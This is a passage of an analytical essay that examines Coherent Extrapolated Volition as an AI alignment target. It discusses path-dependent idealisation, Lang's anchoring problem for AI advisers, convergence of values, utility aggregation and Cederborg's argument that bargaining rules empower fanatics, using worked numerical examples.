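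An ideal Bayesian learning facts would reach the same conclusion whatever order the evidence came in, because she multiplies her odds by a number for each piece of evidence, and multiplication gives the same answer in any order. But order can matter when an argument changes how a person responds to later arguments, as moral arguments often seem to do.

Carlsmith's objection about indeterminacy generalises from cases like this. Its premises are that several ways of idealising a person are equally good, that they would lead her to different values, and that nothing else about her singles out one of them. If so, there are several answers to what she would want, and none is better justified than the others.

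The second assumption is an empirical claim about what people would conclude after a very long time, and there is little evidence for it. Researchers could give two randomly chosen groups the same arguments in opposite orders, but this would only show the effect of order over days or weeks. It would also only show the average effect, since nobody can hear an argument for the first time twice. Carlsmith grants that different paths might converge. He also thinks that some vagueness is tolerable, just as some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly where baldness begins.

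### Deferring to an idealised self

Even if every path led Ines to the same values, that would not oblige her to adopt them. Carlsmith describes a friend who was distressed that his idealised self might be a villain like Voldemort. The friend seemed to assume that he would then have to accept the villain's values. Carlsmith thinks he could reject them, because what he would become under certain conditions is one more fact for him to respond to.

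The argument behind this is that deferring can't go on for ever. Suppose Ines believes that she should do whatever she would do if she were fully informed. She then becomes fully informed and has to write her will. Under her rule, she should do whatever a fully informed Ines would do, but that doesn't help her decide, because she is now the fully informed Ines. She has to decide without deferring to anyone. If a fully informed person may decide in this way, Carlsmith sees no reason why an ordinary person may not.

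He calls the mistake *passivity*, meaning that a person treats her values as something to discover when she partly has to create them. He admits that a defender could partly avoid the loop by relying on desires, which often arise without a decision. It is also harder to believe that every choice involves creating values. A person who is about to drink bleach because she thinks it is water only needs to read the label. The objection is strongest for choices such as which of two relatives to care for, where thinking about the choice may form the preference.

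### Reflecting alone

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, thinks that a person who deliberates alone is very likely to get stuck or go badly wrong, and that groups often do too. Humanity as a whole seems to make progress over the very long run, but he worries that this progress is fragile and that nobody understands it well enough to preserve it reliably or reproduce it in an artificial setting.

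This applies most directly to Clara, whose copies could all get stuck in the same error. In ordinary life, a friend might tell her she was being ridiculous, or she might act on her theory and find that it made her miserable. Studies of deliberative polls offer little reassurance, because their participants deliberated for only a few days and met experts and strangers who disagreed with them.

Carlsmith imagines copies of a person supervising an explorer who tries out a risky idea, with the power to stop her if she starts to lose her way. This would help with dangers that the supervisors could recognise. Another remedy is to include other people, as CEV does when it asks what people would want if they "had grown up farther together". Other people would catch errors that Clara's copies all miss, but her conclusions would then depend on whom she met and when, which may make them more path-dependent.

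### The Anchoring Problem

A person's values also change over an ordinary life, and an adviser who wants to help her live by them has to decide which ones to follow. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) calls this the *Anchoring Problem*. It describes an AI adviser that keeps two models of its user, one of who she is and one of who she aspires to be, and gives advice meant to bring the two closer together. The adviser can "drop anchor" by holding her to the values she started with, or "chase the horizon" by adopting whatever values she now reports.

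In his example, a lapsed vegetarian is staying with a generous host who offers her meat, and she asks the adviser whether to eat it. The adviser reminds her that she wants to be a vegetarian again. She replies that she doesn't recognise herself in that description. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the beginning, she may have changed her mind about eating meat, or she may still hold her old values and be disowning them because dinner smells good. An adviser that sticks to her earlier values would nag her if she has really changed, while one that keeps updating to match what she says now would help her deceive herself if she hasn't.

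Asking her what kind of person she wants to be may not settle it, because her picture of that person may be vague, romanticised or contradictory, and will probably change too.

Lang proposes that the adviser and the user work out together whether she has really changed or is showing weakness of will, a process he calls *co-reasoning*. The adviser might ask what she felt when it mentioned vegetarianism, why the idea no longer appeals to her, and whether she has met similar demands before. If she feels she has betrayed herself, that suggests weakness of will, while if the old ideal now seems to belong to someone else, that suggests real change. Both sides have to give reasons, and a sudden, large change with little explanation needs more support than a small one. If the conversation settles nothing, the adviser leaves its models as they are.

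Lang acknowledges that these signs can mislead. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery but believes this is wrong and feels guilty about it, so an adviser that followed the signs would treat his best act as a lapse. The adviser's questions could also change the user's values instead of revealing them, especially if she trusts it more than she trusts herself. Lang thinks advisers should by default influence people as little as possible, but advice can't be useful without some influence.

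Lang's paper is theoretical, and nobody has shown that an AI can reliably tell these cases apart. Co-reasoning still seems sensible for questions such as what to eat, because the user can ignore the advice and either side can correct a mistake the next day. It would be harder to use in CEV, where the AI predicts a conversation that hasn't taken place, because a predicted Huck could explain himself only as well as the AI already understood him.

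### How far the replies go

Yudkowsky's rule for friends is that nobody should extrapolate a person's volition beyond what she would readily accept. This deals with the problem of Carlsmith's galaxy-sized self, who can't explain what he wants, and with much of Rosati's worry about authority, since the person would recognise the reasons as her own. But the rule doesn't remove path dependence. Ines could readily agree to 70 per cent if an adviser gave her the charity argument first, or to 30 if the adviser started with her family. The rule would also leave some serious errors uncorrected. An ancient Greek who readily accepted only small changes might go on wanting a glorious death in battle.

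An AI could instead act only where all reasonable idealisations of a person agree. Arbital applies a similar test to agreement between people, and the AI could apply it to the possible versions of one person. Under every rule above, Ines leaves at least 10 per cent each to charity and her family, so the AI could safely warn her against leaving everything to either. Carlsmith similarly expects that almost none of his possible selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks. This approach is the best answer to indeterminacy, because it needs only partial agreement. It is still partly circular, since someone has to say which idealisations are reasonable, but people can agree to exclude brainwashing without agreeing on a full list. Its main limitation is that it often gives no answer where one is needed, as when Ines has to choose exact percentages for her will.

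Letting people choose how they will reflect gives the result a better claim to authority. If Ines chose to hear both arguments before forming a view, the 50 per cent she arrived at would be more her own than if a stranger had chosen the procedure. She could also be cautious and choose a process unlikely to overturn her firmest convictions. But people can choose badly. Someone might decide to listen to a single preacher for the rest of his life and never find out what he had missed. Appealing to what he would choose if he were better informed brings back the circularity, because someone else would then be deciding how to inform him.

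Carlsmith concludes, more modestly, that people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and that they can choose how far to trust the conclusions various versions of themselves would reach. He treats those versions as advisers, none of whom has the final say. He would listen closely to a version of himself who had seen much more of the world but was no smarter than he is, and would trust later versions less as they became harder to understand.

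This answers the objections about circularity, indeterminacy and passivity by giving up the claim that an idealised self sets the standard for the actual one. It doesn't make the advice more reliable, so Wei Dai's worry remains, though it matters less when the person can reject the advice. The view suits an AI that advises people much better than one that acts for them. An adviser could show Ines both forecasts, one ending at 90 per cent and the other at 10, explain how she would reach each, and leave her to write the will. An AI that had to write the will for her would still need a rule for choosing between the forecasts.

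## Problems with combining everyone's extrapolated volitions

Even if an AI could work out exactly what each person would want after ideal reflection, it would have about eight billion volitions and only one world to act on. Under CEV, the AI would act on the wishes that people share, and it would need some way to weigh wishes that conflict. Knowing each person's volition perfectly wouldn't settle how many wishes people share or how to weigh the rest.

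### Whether reflective people would agree

There are reasons to hope that people's extrapolated volitions would converge. People with very different worldviews already value health, wealth and autonomy. Attitudes to slavery, democracy and the position of women have also moved in the same direction in much of the world. And if Yudkowsky is right that many disputes come from factual mistakes or poor reasoning, AI advisers could correct those errors far faster than people do now.

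Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, finds these arguments weak. People may agree about health only because it is useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfying preferences matters both want to cure malaria. With enough technology, the first might turn everyone's life into undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left, which the second would consider a disaster.

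People also have practical reasons to conform. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A historian who saw only the change in belief might take it for moral convergence. Some past progress also happened because mistreated groups protested, which chickens on factory farms can't do.

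Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart. This comparison assumes that nothing keeps pulling people's views back together as they reflect. Suppose two people's views start at the same point on a line, and each view moves one unit left or right at random with every step of reflection. After n steps the typical gap between them is √(2n), or about 4.5 units after 10 steps and 141 after 10,000. But if good arguments also pull each view a tenth of the way back towards a common point at every step, the typical gap levels off at about 3.2 units.

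Whether reflection makes people's values diverge depends on whether arguments lead them to the same conclusions. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people would converge if there are no objective moral truths, because too many details would remain open. Even two people who both wanted to maximise happiness would have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of mind produce it most efficiently, and which possible experiences are best. If there are objective moral truths, people are more likely to end up with the same beliefs, but the truth might seem so alien that they wouldn't act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare telling someone the results of a million years of reflection to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

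The difficulty of persuading the priest matters less for CEV, which doesn't require actual people to be convinced. A lack of motivation would still matter, because a moral belief that someone held without caring about it wouldn't be part of what she wanted. Greater wealth wouldn't necessarily make people care more, either. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their fortunes without spending the capital, and that they give away about $50 billion. They treat this as only weak evidence about a much richer future.

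Defenders of CEV can reply that it needs agreement only where it acts. Arbital compares the task to fetching juice for two people when you can carry only one kind. You bring a kind they both like, or if there isn't one, perhaps flip a coin. According to Arbital, a theory is wrong about what helping is if it implies that nobody can help a large group of people whose wishes aren't perfectly consistent. Moorhouse and MacAskill also set a much higher standard than CEV has to meet, because they ask whether people would bring about a future nearly as good as possible. CEV could be worth having even if it only prevented disasters.

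This reply works well for disasters, but less well where doing nothing also favours one side. A contributor to *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who think a great future must stay recognisably human with people who think it must be radically different, perhaps with AI successors in charge. Both groups want to avoid obvious catastrophes. If an AI only prevented those, whoever first managed to build such successors could settle the question for everyone. If the AI also stopped anyone from building them until people agreed, those who want a recognisably human future would get their way in the meantime. Yudkowsky's preference for keeping options open favours the second course, but people could also disagree about whether to handle disagreements that way.

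### Whose volitions count

If the AI asks extrapolated humanity whom to include, it has already excluded everyone else from that decision. Suppose a group of 100 people has 30 pigs. After reflection, the people would vote 55 to 45 against giving pigs any weight, while the pigs' extrapolated volitions would all favour including pigs. The pigs are excluded if only the people vote, but included by 75 to 55 if the pigs vote too. Each electorate would vote to keep its own membership, so the result can't show which one the builders should have started with.

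Arbital argues for starting with only living humans because they can add others later, whereas including animals from the start might be a permanent mistake. Extrapolated animals could have very strange wishes and outvote everyone else. Arbital makes the same argument against initially including all intelligent life in the universe.

These arguments would also justify including only the people who build the AI, since their volitions could add everyone else if that were right. Arbital acknowledges this and adds a political reason for including everyone alive. Living people can object to the project, withdraw their support or fight over it, and "everyone alive" is an obvious boundary for them to agree on. Animals and the dead are left out because they won't object. Babies and isolated tribes won't object either, but Arbital includes them, partly because ignoring powerless people who are alive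 seems worse than ignoring the dead, and partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes. This last reason also applies to future generations, who are not included.

In the discussion below the Arbital page, one critic denies that it is obvious whose volitions should count. A rich person might want to weight people by their present influence, a traditionalist might want to include everyone who has ever lived, and a mother of many children might want to include future people. The critic also points out that if the aim is to avoid conflict, each party needs enough influence to make cooperating worthwhile. Equal votes would take away most of the influence that researchers, investors and regulators now have, so they might have good reason to resist.

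Equal votes for living people still seem easier to defend than the alternatives, if only because nobody can buy influence or gain it by having more children. But choosing equal votes is a moral and political judgment that the builders have to make before the AI extrapolates anything.

### How to compare strengths of wish

The builders also need a way to tell whether one person's wish is stronger than another's. In a discussion of *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan suggests that a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi is more relevant here than Kenneth Arrow's better-known one. Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Harsanyi's theorem uses strengths of preference as well as rankings. If each person and the group as a whole choose consistently under risk, and the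 group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members':

U(group) = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten leaves her own choices unchanged but makes her count ten times as much in the sum.

An apparently fair solution is to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. Suppose Leila and Omar are choosing what to build on an empty site. Leila gives a park 10, a library 4 and a car park 0. Omar gives the library 10, the park 2 and the car park 0. After rescaling, the library wins by 1.4 to 1.2. Then someone proposes an incinerator, which Leila gives 0 and Omar gives −40. Rescaling now makes the park win by 1.84 to 1.4, although neither of them has changed their mind about the park or the library.

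| | Leila | Omar, before the incinerator | Omar, after it | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 1.2 | 1.84 |
| Library | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Car park | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Incinerator | 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

The park now wins, although nobody wants the incinerator and neither person's view of the park or the library has changed. Omar's preference for the library looks trivial next to his fear of the incinerator. A superintelligence could list outcomes far worse than an incinerator, so under this rule the choice among good futures might depend on which terrible outcomes it listed.

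The AI could instead measure how much pleasure each person would get, but then people who feel things intensely would count for more. Pleasure can also be the wrong measure, as in Arbital's example of serving a vegetarian pepperoni pizza because it would taste best to her.

Yudkowsky would let extrapolated humanity replace the initial procedure for combining people's views, but the AI needs such a procedure to find out what they would replace it with. The choice of initial procedure would hardly matter if many different ones led to the same replacement, but nobody has shown that they would, and in the pigs example they don't.

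### Bargaining with people who want to harm others

People who disagree can often still make a deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of society, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took all the other galaxies within reach, both could get nearly everything they wanted. Other groups might share the same resources. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could create a society that has both. Trade works less well between groups who want the same resources for incompatible ends, such as worshipping different gods.

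Bostrom's parliamentary model is one way to reach such deals. Each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate, then vote. They must negotiate as though a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, although no lottery takes place. This pretence gives minorities something to bargain with, because a majority that ignored them would expect to lose some of the time.

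In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Thomas Cederborg argues that this rule gives great power to people who want to hurt others. He assumes that every delegate represents its person perfectly, so the problem doesn't come from faulty extrapolation. In his example, a few fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. They actually want to punish heretics and aren't bluffing to get a better deal.

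In an example with invented numbers, one person in 100 is a fanatic, and the other 99 value an empty future at 0.

| Outcome | Value to each of the 99 | Value to the fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| Good future | 1 | 0 |
| Lesser punishment | −50 | 10 |
| Maximum punishment | −10,000 | 100 |
| No deal: 99% good future, 1% maximum punishment | −99.01 | 1 |

Without a deal, the delegates of the 99 expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −99.01. They would rather accept the lesser punishment for certain, at −50, and so would the fanatic, who gets 10 instead of 1. All 100 delegates can therefore agree to vote for it. The danger that makes the 99 give in comes only from the rules of the negotiation. If the AI had instead carried out the most popular option when the delegates refused a deal, the good future would have won by 99 votes to 1.

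They might reach a better deal than this. The fanatic would accept any deal worth more than 1 to him, such as slightly more than a 10 per cent chance of the lesser punishment and otherwise the good future. Even that leaves everyone else at about −4, worse off than in an empty future. In the note he added to Arbital, Yudkowsky uses milder numbers, with hell only 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Without a deal, the expected value for ordinary people is then 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so a fanatical 1 per cent could demand that the whole future be used as they liked.

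Extrapolation might leave no fanatics. Someone who wants to punish heretics because he thinks God commands it might no longer want to if he learned that God doesn't exist. But such wishes may not all rest on factual mistakes. Fewer fanatics would also have less power, unless they could threaten something worse. A single fanatic among eight billion people would need a punishment billions of times as bad as a good future is good, which Cederborg thinks a sufficiently clever AI could devise.

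One possible fix is for the delegates to drop the pretence of a lottery and follow the majority, which would leave the fanatic with no influence. But as Cederborg points out, 51 per cent of people could then do whatever they liked to the other 49 per cent.

The AI could limit how negative any outcome's value can be. If the maximum punishment counted as only −1, the 99 would expect 0.98 without a deal and would give up at most a little to get one. But the same limit would make the AI choose a gamble with a 51 per cent chance of a good future and a 49 per cent chance of endless torture over an empty world. Rescaling everyone's values to run from 0 to 1 would not help. The lesser punishment would score 0.995 and the good future 1, so the AI would conclude that people hardly mind which they get.

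A better idea is to change what happens if the delegates don't agree. Yudkowsky accepts that negotiations shouldn't start from a random choice of dictator. Suppose that without a deal the AI does nothing, which is worth 0 to everyone. The 99 would then reject any deal that left them below 0, so the most the fanatic could get is about a 2 per cent chance of the lesser punishment. This removes most of his power but gives every delegate a veto, including the delegate of anyone who would prefer an empty world. The value of 0 is also too high if a less careful group would build its own AI after the negotiations failed. Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that people who can credibly threaten to make the world worse may extort concessions from those who care, so a fanatic with some power outside the parliament could recover his advantage.

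Cederborg's own fix is for the AI to ignore a preference about a person unless it expresses concern for her well-being or she approves of the AI taking it into account. In the example, the AI would disregard the fanatic's wish to punish the other 99, so his delegate would have no reason to vote for the maximum punishment and the good future would win.

This deals with the example, but the rule needs more detail. Suppose Alice wants the AI to stop Steve from beating Bob. Steve doesn't approve of her wish, and it isn't concern for his well-being. But the wish is also about Bob, so the AI needs to know which of them decides whether it counts. The rule also protects only the people whose volitions the AI extrapolates. Arbital describes a majority who would happily own and mistreat artificial beings as long as they themselves had rights. If the AI didn't extrapolate the artificial beings' volitions,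 Cederborg's rule would allow the majority's wish.

Cederborg offers the rule as an example of a large family of designs. He thinks any AI that does what a group wants is extremely dangerous for the individuals in it, because no individual can meaningfully influence which preferences about her the AI adopts. Democracies have a similar problem and limit it by giving people rights that a majority can't easily remove. Cederborg's rule would work like a right that the builders wrote in advance. Yudkowsky refused to write any because he expected to get some of them wrong. Cederborg's example is a strong reason to accept that risk for at least one right, since a badly worded protection against torture is probably better than none.

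### Rejecting the target

Other critics think that nobody should look for humanity's shared volition at all. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, attribute to Yudkowsky and others the view that people share a deep objective and disagree only because they misunderstand something. They reply that societies work even though no argument would make their members want the same things. In their account, societies hold together through their ways of resolving conflict, including a common sense of what is appropriate in each setting. They think a chatbot should likewise follow the norms of wherever it is used, since a joke that suits a comedy forum may be out of place in technical support. They suspect that aiming for alignment may lead one group to impose its values on others.

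This is an unfair description of CEV. Arbital says it is unlikely that all people share the same underlying moral values, and its version of CEV has the AI leave alone whatever they don't agree on. Extrapolated humanity could also choose to keep local norms. A defender might add that, while a forum's members can agree on which jokes are acceptable there, a superintelligence's treatment of the climate or of other AIs would affect every community. Leibo and colleagues' argument is more persuasive for the chatbots they mainly discuss, which don't need a theory of humanity's volition to behave well.

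Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also prefer many standards to one. They propose that each AI system follow norms suited to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those norms. Many AIs would serve different purposes, and no single powerful AI would have to represent humanity. This avoids adding up everyone's wishes, but not the other problems. Someone must decide who has a stake, and a negotiation about norms needs a rule for what happens without agreement, as Cederborg's parliament does. A defender of CEV could also object that the proposal assumes no single AI will become powerful enough to ignore the rest. If one does, people would still have to decide what it should do.

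Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object that negotiations among people with harmful values may endorse those values. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide think a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly, and a survey in which 54 per cent of people in Lebanon had used personal connections to get public services. They propose a minimum standard that no local preference may override. Their standard requires an AI to be competent at solving the user's problem, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and the rule of law (predictable and evenly applied rules). Above that minimum, the AI may adapt to different cultures, for example in how it balances individual and family interests.

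Kazeev and Phan object that CEV still defines the right answer as what people would want, so it requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation. Their standard has the advantage that developers can already test an AI's accuracy against facts. But the survey results are evidence about what people want or do now, and CEV was designed to correct present wishes. Kazeev and Phan describe using connections as a reasonable response to bad institutions, which suggests that many of these people would want something else under better conditions. They also defend their standard as what people want from AI when they reflect, which is itself a modest extrapolation. The standard also leaves much undecided, since an honest, accurate and law-abiding AI could help either side in the dispute about AI successors.

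*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious alternative. It compares current safety research to twentieth-century psychology, which studied illness far more than living well, and argues that AI systems should support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. The proposal tries to avoid paternalism by letting individuals and communities decide what flourishing means for them, and by having many centres of oversight. For instance, a user could authorise an AI to help her bring her everyday actions into line with her deeper goals.

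Laukkonen and colleagues' approach, unlike CEV, lets the user give consent and withdraw it. She can also reject a mistaken account of her deeper goals, which a person can't do if an AI has only predicted her volition. A defender of CEV would answer that the user's consent covers only her own life. A community may believe that flourishing includes raising its children to distrust outsiders, but neither the children nor the outsiders agreed to that. Some authority has to set limits between communities. CEV is a proposal for choosing those limits, and Yudkowsky expected them to be few. Their approach therefore suits the assistants people use now. A successful CEV might also recommend it, though nobody could know that in advance.

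### Checking the answer

Builders who ran CEV would have no independent way to tell whether its answer was right, because if they already knew what humanity would want after ideal reflection, they wouldn't need the AI to work it out. They could compare its short-term predictions with what people said a week or a year later, but accuracy over a year would be weak evidence that it could predict the result of decades of imagined growth.

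Builders who look at the answer are tempted to overrule it if they dislike it, so they might reject a good future, as Yudkowsky's American of 1800 would have done. But if they refuse to look, they can't catch their own errors. Arbital imagines ancient Greeks who virtuously refuse to look at what their version of CEV proposes, and whose AI turns their world into paperclips because they made a technical mistake. Inspecting the AI's workings might also be unsafe, because the futures it simulates could contain things that manipulate whoever sees them.

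Keeping the predicted outcome secret also helps people agree on a method, as in Arbital's example of the two physicists. Once the builders publish the prediction, everyone can see who gains and who loses, and the losers have a reason to call the method faulty. They might be right, but outsiders could be unable to tell an honest error in the extrapolation from an unwelcome truth about what people want.

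Trying again after a bad answer is also risky. Arbital warns that a project that kept revising its definition until an answer looked acceptable would probably stop at the first version whose remaining flaws were hidden. Several teams could each build a version independently and compare results. If the results differed, at least one team must have gone wrong. Matching results would be more reassuring, but the teams might all have used similar training data or made the same assumption about how to weigh wishes.

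The builders shape the result by deciding whose volitions to extrapolate, how to compare them and what happens without agreement. Even Arbital's safeguard, which lets the contributors' extrapolated volition reject the outcome, weights each contributor by how much she contributed. It also requires the AI to remove some of the extrapolated people's thoughts, including any worry that someone will check their decision and any hope among the contributors of getting a better deal by rejecting the outcome. These deletions have a purpose, but they move the result further from what those people would actually decide.

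Arbital recommends building a more limited AI first. This would only postpone these choices, as a reply in the discussion of *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) points out, because people could still use an AI that follows instructions to build one that acts for a whole group. The delay would be useful if they spent it testing rules such as Cederborg's on small groups, whose members could look at the result and say whether they would accept it.
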